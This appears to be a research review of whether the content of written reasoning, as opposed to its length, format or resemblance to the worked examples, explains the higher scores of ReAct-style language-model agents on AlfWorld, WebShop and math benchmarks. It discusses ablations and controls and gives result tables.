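# Does the content of prompted reasoning explain why language-model agents perform better?

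## How agents are prompted to reason, and what could explain the gains

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it finishes a task or runs out of steps. Developers steer the agent largely through its prompt, the text the model reads before it produces anything. Since 2022, they have commonly had the agent write a few sentences of reasoning before it acts, or given it a plan or notes from earlier attempts. Scores often go up, and developers usually credit the content of the added text, on the view that the agent did better because it had a better plan.

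The content of the reasoning may explain why agents score higher, but the higher score alone is not enough evidence for this. A sentence of reasoning also adds length, a layout and a familiar pattern to copy, and any of these might help a language model.

### The agent loop in one household task

Much of the evidence comes from AlfWorld (also spelled ALFWorld), a text game about household chores. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game, which translates simulated rooms into text. The agent types commands such as "go to", "open", "take" and "put", and the game replies with a line of description. If a command fails, the game replies "Nothing happens" and gives no reason. There are six types of task: placing an object somewhere, examining it under a lamp, cleaning, heating or cooling it before placing it, and placing two objects. The usual test set has 134 games,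 all in rooms that do not appear in the training games.

In one of these games the goal is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The opening text lists the furniture (six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops, a fridge, a sink and so on) but not what is in or on it. When the agent goes to countertop 2, the game lists a cup, a plate, a knife and a few other things. The agent then has to take the knife, go to the sink, clean the knife, go to a countertop and put it down. An agent that knew where the knife was could finish in six commands. Most of the difficulty is in searching sensibly and keeping track of which step comes next.

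After every step, the program appends the command and the reply to the prompt. The model then reads the whole record, called the context, and produces the next command. The context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Given cₜ, the model assigns a probability to each possible next action. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the context holds all the information the model can use about this kitchen.

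A model that has never trained on the game also needs examples of how to play it, so the prompt begins with one or two complete solved games. In one, the player has to put a clean lettuce on a dining table. The player checks the fridge, finds the lettuce on the table, takes it, washes it in the sink, and brings it back. The agent's own game follows in the same layout.

*WebShop* (2022) introduced another benchmark that recurs in this literature, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a written request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140. It then searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys a product. The site's text is much messier than AlfWorld's. An episode succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement, but a separate score gives partial credit.

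### ReAct and its results of 2022

The method behind most of this debate is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed letting the agent write free text, called a thought, as one more kind of action. A thought doesn't change the game, which just returns "OK". It only adds to the context, so the next context, cₜ₊₁, is the current context, cₜ, plus the thought. A thought can therefore affect the agent's performance only as text the model reads later or through the computation the model does while writing it.

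To get an agent to write thoughts, the researchers added thoughts by hand to the solved AlfWorld games used as worked examples. These thoughts serve four purposes, all shown in the lettuce example. The first thought breaks the goal into parts (find a lettuce, clean it, put it on the table). The second lists likely places to find a lettuce and gives a plan to check them in turn. Later thoughts record that one part is complete and name the next. Thoughts are sparse, with five for eight commands, and during its own game the agent decides when to write one.

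Yao and colleagues built the Act baseline from the same solved games with the thoughts removed, although the Act prompt they print for the cleaning task still contains one thought, about putting the lettuce on the table. The model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, used without further training. For each task type, they annotated three games and made six prompts, each containing two of the games in a different order or combination. The best ReAct prompt set solved 71% of the test games and the best Act set 45%. On WebShop, with a single worked example, ReAct succeeded on 40% of requests and Act on 30.1%. Their partial-credit scores were closer, at 66.6 for ReAct and 62.3 for Act.

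The AlfWorld result clearly favors ReAct over Act. Even the worst of the six ReAct trials, at 48%, beat the best Act trial, and ReAct led in all six paired comparisons. The size of the advantage is less certain. ReAct solved 57% of games on average across the six prompts, so the headline figure partly reflects a lucky prompt. The published scores for individual task types also appear to be the best of six within each type, since they average well above the overall figures. Weighted by the number of games of each type, they come to 101 of 134 games for ReAct and 85 for Act. A developer who could pick a good prompt for each type would therefore have seen a gap of about 12 points, less than half of the headline 26.

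These numbers are out of date. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a ReAct agent running on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model far smaller than PaLM, solved 98.8% of the unseen AlfWorld games but only 38.1% of WebShop requests. In *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), even a 7-billion-parameter model reached 96.1% on AlfWorld and 82.6% on WebShop after training on the tasks themselves. A strong agent therefore has almost no room to improve on AlfWorld, and a test there of how thoughts affect performance could miss a real effect.

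Even strong models can be sensitive to the prompts, tools and control code around them. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) used an automated process to rewrite all three while leaving the models unchanged. On AlfWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 83.6% to 94.8% and GPT-5.4 from 76.9% to 97.8%, counting a game as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The team measured these gains on the same games that guided the rewriting, which probably inflates them. Still, GPT-5.4's gain of about 21 points suggests that the material around a model can greatly affect its performance, for reasons that may have little to do with reasoning.

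### The original test of content

Yao and colleagues tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered by running a second comparison, called ReAct-IM after Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics method that fed descriptions of the scene and the task back to the model. They took the same solved games and rewrote the thoughts so that each one only broke down the current goal or restated the part still to be done. They removed thoughts about when a part was complete, what the next part should be, or where objects tend to be. The restatements were also frequent. In the lettuce example, "First I need to find a lettuce" comes before four commands in a row, and there are nine thoughts in total, compared with five in ReAct's version.

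ReAct-IM solved 53% of games with its best prompt set and 48% on average, against 71% and 57% for ReAct. This gap supports the view that the content of thoughts matters. Both agents saw examples of the same games and wrote thoughts in the same format, but ReAct-IM wrote more thoughts and did worse. If any text in the thought position were enough, ReAct-IM should have done about as well as ReAct. Its best scores were lower even than those of Act, which wrote no thoughts, on four of the six task types.

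The knife game illustrates how the content of reasoning might improve an agent's performance. Act found the knife at the second place it looked, then tried to clean it while standing at a countertop, got "Nothing happens", and got stuck in a loop. ReAct searched much less efficiently, visiting eleven places and passing closed cabinets and drawers without opening any. But once it had the knife, it wrote that it needed to go to the sink and clean it, and it did so. ReAct-IM began by misstating the goal as finding "a clean knife". It put the unwashed knife on the countertop and then kept repeating the same command. In this one game, the thought naming the next step seems to have made the difference, and the thought about likely locations seems not to have helped.

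But ReAct-IM's thoughts had less content and were also more frequent and highly repetitive. Language models tend to continue a pattern they have just read, so examples full of repeated lines could encourage an agent to get stuck repeating itself, whatever their content. The average gap of nine points therefore reflects all three differences together.

### Five explanations for the same gain

The first possible explanation, and the one developers usually have in mind, is that a thought contains information about the task, such as a plan or a record of progress, which the agent uses to choose better actions. Yao and colleagues interpreted their results this way, noting that Act often failed to break goals into parts or lost track of the state of the game.

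Extra computation could also explain the gains. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. Each new token can build on the computation done for earlier ones, so an agent that writes forty tokens before its command has more computation available for choosing it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, cite theoretical work supporting this explanation, along with experiments in which meaningless filler sometimes worked in place of written reasoning. Ordinary ablations, which remove a component to see what it contributed, cannot rule this explanation out. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an agent for visual puzzles whose score fell from 57.5% to 51.75% without its private scratchpad. As the paper acknowledges, the loss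 could come from having fewer tokens to deliberate with, from losing a separate place to write, or from both.

Thoughts may also work as format cues. In ReAct's examples, a thought tends to appear where one part of the task ends and another begins, so a line starting with "think:" could mark the change of phase regardless of its content. Findings from outside agent research make this plausible. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which random labels in worked examples barely hurt performance, and others in which examples with invalid reasoning kept most of the benefit of valid ones. Whether these findings carry over to an agent that must act many times in a row is an open question.

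A fourth explanation is that the worked examples resemble the task. ReAct's AlfWorld prompts always use examples of the same type as the game to be played, so the agent can copy much of the solution and change the nouns. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, later argued that this resemblance is the main driver of ReAct's performance. Resemblance alone cannot explain ReAct's lead over Act, because both used the same solved games, but thoughts may make the copying easier. In the lettuce example, one thought reads "Now I find a lettuce (1). Next, I need to take it." In the knife game, the agent produced the same two sentences with "knife" in place of "lettuce". The agent could be reasoning about its progress, or filling in a template that happens to contain the right next command.

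Finally, a thought may help by restating something the model has already learned. Chen and Chen propose this for agents that predict the result of each possible action before choosing one, and the idea extends to ReAct. PaLM had already learned that lettuce is often in the fridge, but writing this down may still help by putting it next to the decision it bears on, where the model is more likely to use it. On this account, the content matters even though it isn't new, and the thought must be about the right object at the right time. This makes restatement hard to distinguish from the first explanation, but if restatement explains the gains, a developer would do better to prompt the agent to recall relevant facts than to supply new ones.

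These explanations are compatible, and a given thought may also have no effect. Mouseli and Moayedi note that a reasoning trace may describe a decision without causing it. An agent's action can even contradict its thought. In a WebShop run printed by Yao and colleagues, an agent asked for a sixteen-pack of banana chips wrote that the option "pack of 6" seemed good to buy, then clicked the pack of 16 and received full marks.

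### Three texts an experimenter can change

Researchers test these explanations by altering one of three kinds of text and observing the effect on the agent's actions. A result for one kind may not hold for the others.

Thoughts in worked examples are fixed before the episode begins. A researcher can delete them, scramble them or replace them with empty encouragement, and the agent may still write sensible thoughts of its own during the episode. If the score holds up, the agent did not need good thoughts in its examples, but it may well have needed the thoughts it wrote itself.

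Supplied guidance comes from outside the agent's current reasoning. For example, ACE, one of the baselines Oh and colleagues use, gives the agent a playbook of strategies and pitfalls drawn from training tasks in advance. Such guidance can contain facts the model couldn't otherwise get, so its content is more likely to affect performance. The notes that Chen and Chen study are a borderline case. The agent's own model writes many of them, but a separate planning procedure requests a note for each candidate action and presents it when the model scores that action.

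The agent's own thoughts are harder to alter because they do not exist until the episode is under way. The researcher has to interrupt the agent, change what it has just written and let it continue. Yao and colleagues gave an early demonstration on AlfWorld, in which a failing run succeeded after a person deleted one false sentence from a thought and added some hints to another. This was a single case, and the hints drew on the person's knowledge of the game, so the edit was partly human guidance. Mouseli and Moayedi intervene more systematically, by giving an agent reasoning that the same model wrote for a different history of events.

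ReAct and Act differ in two of these texts at once. Removing the thoughts from the examples also stops the agent from writing its own thoughts during the game, so the 26-point gap could come from either loss or both. ReAct-IM has the same problem, because an agent shown repetitive thoughts also writes repetitive thoughts.

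## Choosing what to remove and what to hold fixed

The claim that reasoning helps an agent is hard to disprove because almost any rise in the score seems to support it. A researcher can make the claim testable by naming the part of the reasoning that supposedly raises the score, then predicting how the score will change when only that part is removed. If the score stays up, that part was probably not responsible for the rise.

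### From a claim to a prediction

The researcher first checks that there is a gain to explain by running the agent with and without its thoughts, keeping the model, tasks, worked examples and step limit the same. Sometimes there is no gain. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed worked examples that show written reasoning, or a chain of thought, before each answer. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. But on a set of algebra questions, the score of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, fell from 25.5% to 20.6%, so there was no gain to explain.

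Next, the researcher names the component believed to cause the gain and builds a control that lacks only that component. Suppose a developer believes ReAct works because its thoughts name the next part of the task. A fair control keeps the thoughts in the same places, at the same length and in the same style, but removes any mention of the next part. If the developer is right, the score should fall to about the level of Act. If the score barely changes, the gain must come from something the control kept. ReAct-IM was an early attempt at such a control, but it changed more than the content of the thoughts.

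A simple measure helps in reading the result:

retained share = (control score − score without reasoning) / (full score − score without reasoning)

A value near 1 means the control kept nearly all of the gain, a value near 0 means it kept almost none, and a negative value means the replacement text hurt performance. Papers often divide the control score by the full score instead, which makes a control look better than it is because a model gets some answers right without any reasoning.

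### What each control removes

The table shows how each control should affect the gain under the five rival explanations: information, computation, format, copying from similar examples, and recall of known facts.

| Control | Removes | Keeps | Gain survives if it came from | Gain disappears if it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | The whole thought | Actions and observations | None of the five | Any of the five |
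| Filler, such as dots | All meaning | Length, position | Computation; format, if the line keeps its usual opening | Information, copying, recall |
| Generic or placebo text | Everything about the task | Length, position, ordinary language | Computation, format | Information, copying, recall |
| Reordered text | The sequence of statements | Every statement, length, position | Computation, format, recall; information, unless the sequence carried it | Copying, if the agent copied steps in order; information carried by the sequence |
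| Text shuffled between cases of one task | The match between text and case | General procedure, vocabulary, length | Computation, format, copying; information about the general procedure | Information about the case; recall of facts about its objects |
| Text from another task | Facts and procedure | Coherent reasoning, length, position | Computation, format | Information, copying, recall |
| Flawed text | Correctness | Topic, vocabulary, length, position | Computation, format; recall, if the text still names the right objects | Information; copying, if the agent copies the error |
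| Correct text from an oracle | Errors and gaps | Topic, position, style | No further rise: computation, format, copying | Further rise: information; recall, if the original left out a useful fact |

Deleting the text shows whether it helps but not why, since all five explanations predict the same loss. The other controls are more useful in pairs. In the household game, for example, the agent picks up the knife and thinks that it must now clean it in the sink. A filler control replaces that thought with a row of dots, while a placebo control replaces it with general advice, such as to take its time and think carefully. Neither contains anything about the knife, but a model that has rarely seen rows of dots in the middle of a task may do worse because they are unfamiliar. If the score also drops with the placebo, missing content is a more convincing explanation.

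A similar pair of controls separates the general procedure from the facts of the case. The first uses a borrowed thought about cleaning a lettuce in the sink, which has the right procedure but the wrong object. The second uses a borrowed thought about finding a nightstand below $140, which has the wrong procedure and the wrong object. If the agent does much better with the lettuce thought than with the nightstand thought, it was probably using the procedure.

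Flawed text is a more demanding test. If a thought contains a mistake, such as putting a dirty knife on the countertop without cleaning it first, an agent that follows its thoughts should do worse than one with no thoughts. But an agent that can already do the task may ignore the mistake, in which case an unchanged score shows only that it did not need the text.

Oracle text comes from someone who knows the solution. It might state, for example, which drawer holds the knife. Unlike the other controls, this one tests whether performance rises further. A rise shows that the agent can act on good information when it has some, but not that the original thoughts contained any. Oracle text can also easily give away part of the answer.

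### Why reordering is weak evidence

Suppose a note in the prompt lists three facts: the knife is on countertop 2, the sink is next to the fridge, and the knife has to end up on countertop 1. Reordering these facts does not change their meaning, so an agent that uses the note's meaning should do equally well with either order. An agent that ignores the note should too, so a steady score after reordering cannot distinguish the two. The researcher needs another control that removes the information, such as replacing the note with one about a different kitchen. That change should hurt an agent that relies on the note but not one that ignores it.

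A drop after reordering is more informative, provided that each statement is still true. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of order on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. In one of their worked examples, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, for a total of 74. They kept the sentences in place but shuffled the numbers, so that Leah had 74 chocolates and her sister had 32. Accuracy fell from 48.5% to 35.8%, and to 23.1% when they scrambled the wording as well. But the scrambled examples were also false, so these drops may reflect the loss of true statements as much as the loss of order.

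In a more revealing test, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer in the worked examples. The examples kept all their information, but the model had to answer before it wrote any reasoning. LaMDA solved 6.1% of the GSM8K problems this way, compared with 14.3% with the reasoning first and 6.5% with none. On a task about tracking coin flips, it scored 50.2%, about chance, compared with 99.6% with the reasoning first. Seeing reasoning in the examples was not enough, and the model had to write its own before it answered. This counts against the idea that the examples helped merely by activating relevant knowledge. But the test does not separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the extra computation, because a model that answers first loses the benefit of both.

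### Filler as a test of computation

Wei and colleagues also ran an early test of extra computation without reasoning, called "variable compute only". They replaced the reasoning in the worked examples with dots, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. LaMDA then wrote dots before its own answers and solved 6.4% of the GSM8K problems, about the same as its score without reasoning. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the method's success.

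There are two reasons to be cautious about this. An equation is shorter than a few sentences of reasoning, so the dots probably gave the model less computation than the text they replaced. The dots may also have been disruptive. On SayCan, a task in which PaLM turned a request to a robot into a list of steps, reasoning raised the score from 80.8% to 91.7%, while dots lowered it to 74.2%. The task had only 120 requests, and PaLM wrote each whole plan without seeing any results. Still, it is the closest of the paper's tasks to the work of an agent, and it suggests that filler can make performance worse.

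Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, later showed that a model can learn to benefit from dots. They trained small models, with 34 million parameters, on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of items, each made of several digits, and the model must decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit position, counting modulo 10:

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10), for three different positions i, j and k

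Models that answered immediately had low accuracy on the harder versions, while models that first produced a row of dots reached 100%. The dots replaced reasoning that adds every pair of items and then looks for a third that completes the sum. The model can add all the pairs at the same time, one at each dot.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Their training had to include written examples of the pairwise method, and examples in which each step depended on an earlier result did not teach them to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues also explain why dots are, in theory, less powerful than written reasoning. Both let a model do more work in parallel, but only written reasoning lets it write down the result of one step and build on it in the next. If an agent does worse with filler than with real thoughts, this rules out the idea that any tokens would work equally well, but the advantage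 of real thoughts could still come from computing in sequence, which depends on having intermediate results to write down.

Pfau and colleagues reported that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but this can't be assumed of newer models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems with a hidden intermediate step. On a two-step problem about the positions of letters, either dots or counting raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On a problem that requires adding two facts, fifty counting tokens raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, while fifty dots raised DeepSeek's only from 21.1% to 24.1%.

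The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer, but not before the question, where the model has nothing to work on yet. A researcher can use the same comparison to test an agent. Filler before the latest observation lengthens the context without giving the model extra computation on that observation, while filler after it does both. If only filler after the observation improves the agent, extra computation is the likely reason.

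### Random labels, wrong equations and invalid logic

Other researchers kept meaningful text in the examples but made it wrong. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave the worked examples random labels in tasks where a model assigns text to a category or chooses among several answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, correct labels mattered very little, while the range of possible labels, the format and the kind of text mattered more. But later studies found that the effect of correct labels varied with the task and the setup, and that larger models could learn an unusual set of labels from the prompt.

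*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) applied the same idea to written reasoning, mainly using the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. On GSM8K, the model solved 10.1% of problems without reasoning and 27.4% with it. When the examples contained wrong equations, such as "5 + 3 = 7", it still solved 24.4%, retaining 83% of the gain. Mismatched text lowered the score more. When the examples paired, for instance, a question about Shawn's toys with reasoning about Teddy's cookies, the model solved 16.6% and retained 38% of the gain, even though the sums were still correct.

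The same kind of error had a very different effect on another task, which asks whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The model scored 71.1% without reasoning and 93.7% with it. The reasoning in the examples states the player's sport, the sport that the activity belongs to, and whether the two match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put in the wrong sport, such as soccer for basketball, the score dropped to 46.0%, far below the score without reasoning and slightly worse than guessing.

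The results probably differ because the examples serve different purposes in the two tasks. The model can't reuse a sum from one math problem in the next, where the numbers differ, so it loses little when the sum is wrong. In the sports task, the answer depends on whether the two sports match, so an example with a wrong match teaches the wrong rule. The drop in the sports task is good evidence that the model used the content of the examples there, even though the math result alone could suggest that content hardly matters.

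Wang and colleagues made the reasoning in their math examples invalid. In a problem about chocolates belonging to Leah and her sister, the invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39, which is the right answer. On a sample of 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% without reasoning, 48.5% with valid examples and 39.5% with invalid ones. They describe this as more than 80% of the original performance. The invalid examples kept 73% of the gain over prompting without reasoning, which is still surprisingly high for examples that make no sense.

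When the researchers replaced the reasoning about Leah's chocolates with an irrelevant story about Patricia's hair and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score without reasoning. But changing the numbers also made the examples end with wrong answers, so this control removed more than relevance. With Patricia's story but Leah's original numbers and answer, the model scored 32.8%.

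The reasoning that the model itself writes is especially important for research on agents. After reading examples with invalid reasoning, the model still wrote mostly coherent reasoning. When its final answer was correct, it had almost always reached it by valid steps, and Wang and colleagues found its text overall indistinguishable from what it wrote after valid examples. Their result is therefore about the reasoning in the examples, not the reasoning the model writes before answering.

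The results with irrelevant examples, if anything, support the opposite conclusion. The researchers checked 20 pieces of reasoning that the model wrote after seeing these examples, and 15 were irrelevant to the question. The model's accuracy also fell sharply. A researcher who corrupts an agent's worked examples should therefore also read the reasoning the agent writes in response.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded to the objection that these findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty. One invalid example justified simplifying a logical expression by claiming that English does not permit multiple negatives. On average across the tasks, Codex performed slightly worse with invalid reasoning than with valid reasoning, but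 better than with no reasoning, although the ranking varied considerably from task to task.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the standard prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. One prompt gave −61 times −3 as 123. So some of the gains that earlier papers had credited to valid reasoning came from prompts with invalid steps. But they could afford to test only one model, and their invalid examples, like the one about Leah's chocolates, always ended with the correct answer. Their evidence is about logical validity and doesn't show how much the topic, the procedure and the correct answers contributed.

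### When flawed examples do harm

Flawed reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples of addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. They kept the questions, correct steps and final answers, but inserted wrong steps between the correct ones, such as a sum that doesn't belong in the calculation. The model scored 7.2% with no examples and 46.4% with clean ones. With the most errors inserted, it scored 6.0%, slightly below its score with no examples.

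Another version checked the effect of length by inserting the same number of true but irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about the five oceans. The model scored 26.6% on this version. Extra material therefore lowered the score somewhat by itself, and the errors probably account for most of the further drop of about 20 points.

Zhou and colleagues also swapped the reasoning among the three examples, so that each question came with the steps for another. The model scored 34.5% on base-9 addition, well above its score without examples. On a task that turns commands into sequences of actions, swapping barely changed the score, which was 32.7% before and 32.8% after. The swapped reasoning belonged to the wrong question but still showed the right procedure, which may be most of what the model needed. The baseline for addition had no examples, however, so part of the gain there may come from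 seeing questions and answers, with or without reasoning.

The most plausible explanation for the conflict with the earlier studies is that the models depended on their examples to different degrees. Everyday arithmetic is common in training data, so text-davinci-002 could probably already reason about it, and the examples mainly prompted it to write out the steps. Addition in base 9 is rare, so GPT-3.5 had to get more of the procedure from the examples. A further test by Wang and colleagues fits this account. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked math solutions, scored 63.8% with valid examples, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with irrelevant ones, compared with 21.8% without reasoning. The examples apparently did little more than prompt it to start reasoning.

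Familiarity with the task does not explain everything. On puzzles about family relations, GPT-3.5 scored 40.0% without examples and 45.7% with clean ones, so it could already do much of the task, yet the most flawed examples lowered its score to 28.3%. The type of flaw may also matter. A false step in an otherwise sound procedure could be easier to imitate than reasoning that is nonsensical throughout, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

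If an agent's score holds steady with flawed reasoning text, it could be that the content never mattered, or that the model was good enough at the task to ignore the errors. These explanations are easier to distinguish on a task the model cannot do without the text. A large drop in score is easier to interpret, especially if the score falls below what the model gets with no text.

### Training on corrupted reasoning

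In the prompting experiments, the model's weights stay the same and only its input changes, whereas a model trained on corrupted reasoning can adapt to the corruption. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic math problems, varying only the reasoning that came with each problem. On problems no longer than those in training, the models scored 100% after training on valid reasoning, 87.6% after training on answers alone, and 81.7% after training on reasoning taken from unrelated problems. Another model, trained on reasoning with the words scrambled in the first tenth of its sentences, scored 99.9%. On longer problems, with 20 operations, it matched the model trained on valid reasoning (83.9% and 83.3%), even though none of its own reasoning passed an automatic check. Puduppully and colleagues cite similar findings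 from maze planning, where models gave correct answers along with invalid reasoning. Like the experiments in which models learned to use dots for 3SUM, these show what kinds of text a model can learn to use. They do not show how an agent already trained on ordinary language will respond when someone scrambles the text in its prompt, because that agent has had no opportunity to learn to use the scrambled version.

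### Text that an agent may choose to open

In all of these experiments, the researcher decides what text the model sees. But many agents now have a library of skills, written procedures or small programs that the agent can open when it needs them, so whether the text reaches the model depends partly on the agent's own behavior. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers measure the benefit of such skills and concludes that the reported gains come from several different comparisons.

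The simplest comparison is between runs with skills and runs without them. SkillsBench, one benchmark in the review, supplied skills curated for each task, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The increase is the total effect of giving an agent suitable skills, including any effect of the longer prompt and the extra computation. It does not measure how well the agent would do if it had to find the right skill in a large shared library.

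Other researchers replace one component, such as the search tool that finds skills, and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. This can show that one search tool is better than another. But even with the better tool, the agent might do worse than it would with no skills, and researchers can only find this out by testing it without them.

Giving agents the same budget with and without the added text helps test whether extra computation explains the gains. Zhang describes a study of web agents in which the gains from added text often disappeared when the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10 and saw a trimmed description of each page. The budgets matched only approximately, and trimming the pages may itself have helped. An exact match would make extra computation a less likely explanation for any remaining gain, but it would not isolate the effect of a skill's content, because adding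 the skill would still change the length and format of the prompt.

It is tempting to look only at the runs in which the agent actually opened a skill, since the skill's text could not have helped in the others. This can produce an effect out of nothing. Let Y₁ be the result of a run with skills available (1 for success, 0 for failure), Y₀ the result of a matching run without them, and R = 1 if the agent opened a skill. The comparison is then

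D = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | R = 1]

where E stands for the average over many runs. Zhang gives an example in which skills do nothing and every run succeeds with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent happens to open a skill only in the runs that are going to succeed. All of those runs succeed, while half of the matching runs without skills do, so D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The skill appears to add 50 percentage points. In the runs where the agent opened nothing, the difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Half of the runs are of each kind, so the average over all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0, which is the true effect.

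Comparing tasks where the agent opened a skill with tasks where it didn't can also mislead, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. Zhang discusses a study of 17 models in which some models did better on tasks where they opened a skill than on other tasks. But on the tasks where they opened one, those models did worse than in matching runs with the skills switched off.

Skills can also affect an agent that never opens them, because their names and descriptions usually sit in the prompt from the start. To measure this effect, a researcher needs a version of the agent that sees the names and descriptions but cannot open the skills. Measuring the effect of reading a skill requires stopping the agent just before it opens one, then continuing the run from that point both with and without the skill's text, with the same names and descriptions in view and the same budget remaining.

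## Changing the thoughts in an agent's worked examples

Bhambri and colleagues tested ReAct by rewriting the thoughts in its worked examples and leaving almost everything else unchanged. In one version, they replaced each thought with a placebo, a sentence of encouragement with no information about the task. The agent often scored about as well as it did with the real thoughts, and they concluded that the content of the thoughts has little effect on performance.

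The scores also support a different reading. The full comparison on AlfWorld covered four models. ReAct's thoughts didn't help two of them, so the placebo had no gain to remove. For the two models that did benefit, the placebo removed the whole gain.

### Models, tasks and settings

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) first tested four models on AlfWorld that spring, in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. That version left out the Act baseline, so its results could not show whether thoughts helped at all. A workshop version later that year added WebShop, and the journal version of May 2025, which lists Bhambri first, includes Act scores for all but one model.

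All the models date from 2023 or 2024. On AlfWorld, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and two releases of GPT-4, along with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 test games. To save money, the team gave GPT-4 and Claude only 60 games, ten of each type. On WebShop, the GPT-3.5 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each got 500 shopping requests. GPT-4 and Claude got 50. The team also tried GPT-4o and Llama on AlfWorld, where both scored zero with every prompt.

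The researchers reused ReAct's public code and again gave the model two worked examples of the same type as the game. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most likely next token, and limited each reply to 100 tokens.

Claude solved no games with the original prompt, so the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time, add no extra information and "Always start with the action". The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. Every Claude run included it, so Claude's scores are comparable with each other, but it may have discouraged Claude from writing thoughts.

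### Six ways to rewrite an example

In the paper's main example, the player has to put a spray bottle on a toilet. In ReAct's version, the player first thinks through the task and lists the likely places for a spray bottle, starting with the cabinets, then opens cabinet 2 and sees the bottle. The table shows the next thought and how each version changes it.

| Version | What the example contains | What it tests |
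|---|---|---|
| ReAct | "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." | The original method |
| Gathered thoughts | One long thought before the first command, explaining that once the player finds the bottle, the next step is to take it; no later thoughts | Whether thoughts need to be mixed in with actions |
| Anonymized thoughts | The same long thought, with "the object" and "the desired location" in place of names | Whether specific objects and places matter |
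| Placebo | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." | Whether the thought needs to be about the task |
| Reversed order | The two original sentences, swapped | Whether order matters |
| Failures | The player tries to put the bottle on the toilet before picking it up, and the game replies "Nothing happens" | Whether mistakes can replace advice about the next step |
| Failures with explanations | The same failed command, then a thought that nothing happened because the player doesn't have the bottle | Whether explaining a mistake adds anything |

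The placebo text appears roughly where the original thoughts did, but it is much shorter. In the prompts printed for another example, about an apple, the first ReAct thought has more than thirty words and the placebo has ten. The number of thoughts also varies, with two in the ReAct prompt, three in the placebo prompt and four in the reversed prompt. A lower score with the placebo could therefore be partly due to the model having fewer tokens to compute with.

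The placebo may also have an effect of its own. Prompt writers have widely used similar phrases to get better answers from models, and the first version of the paper labeled this condition "Magic". If the phrase helps, the placebo will score higher than an empty sentence would.

### The scores

These are the percentages of AlfWorld games that each model solved:

| Version | GPT-3.5-Turbo (134 games) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (134 games) | GPT-4-0314 (60 games) | GPT-4-0613 (60 games) | Claude 3 Opus (60 games) |
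|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 34.3 | 44 | not given | 70 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Gathered thoughts | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40 | 50 |
| Anonymized thoughts | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |

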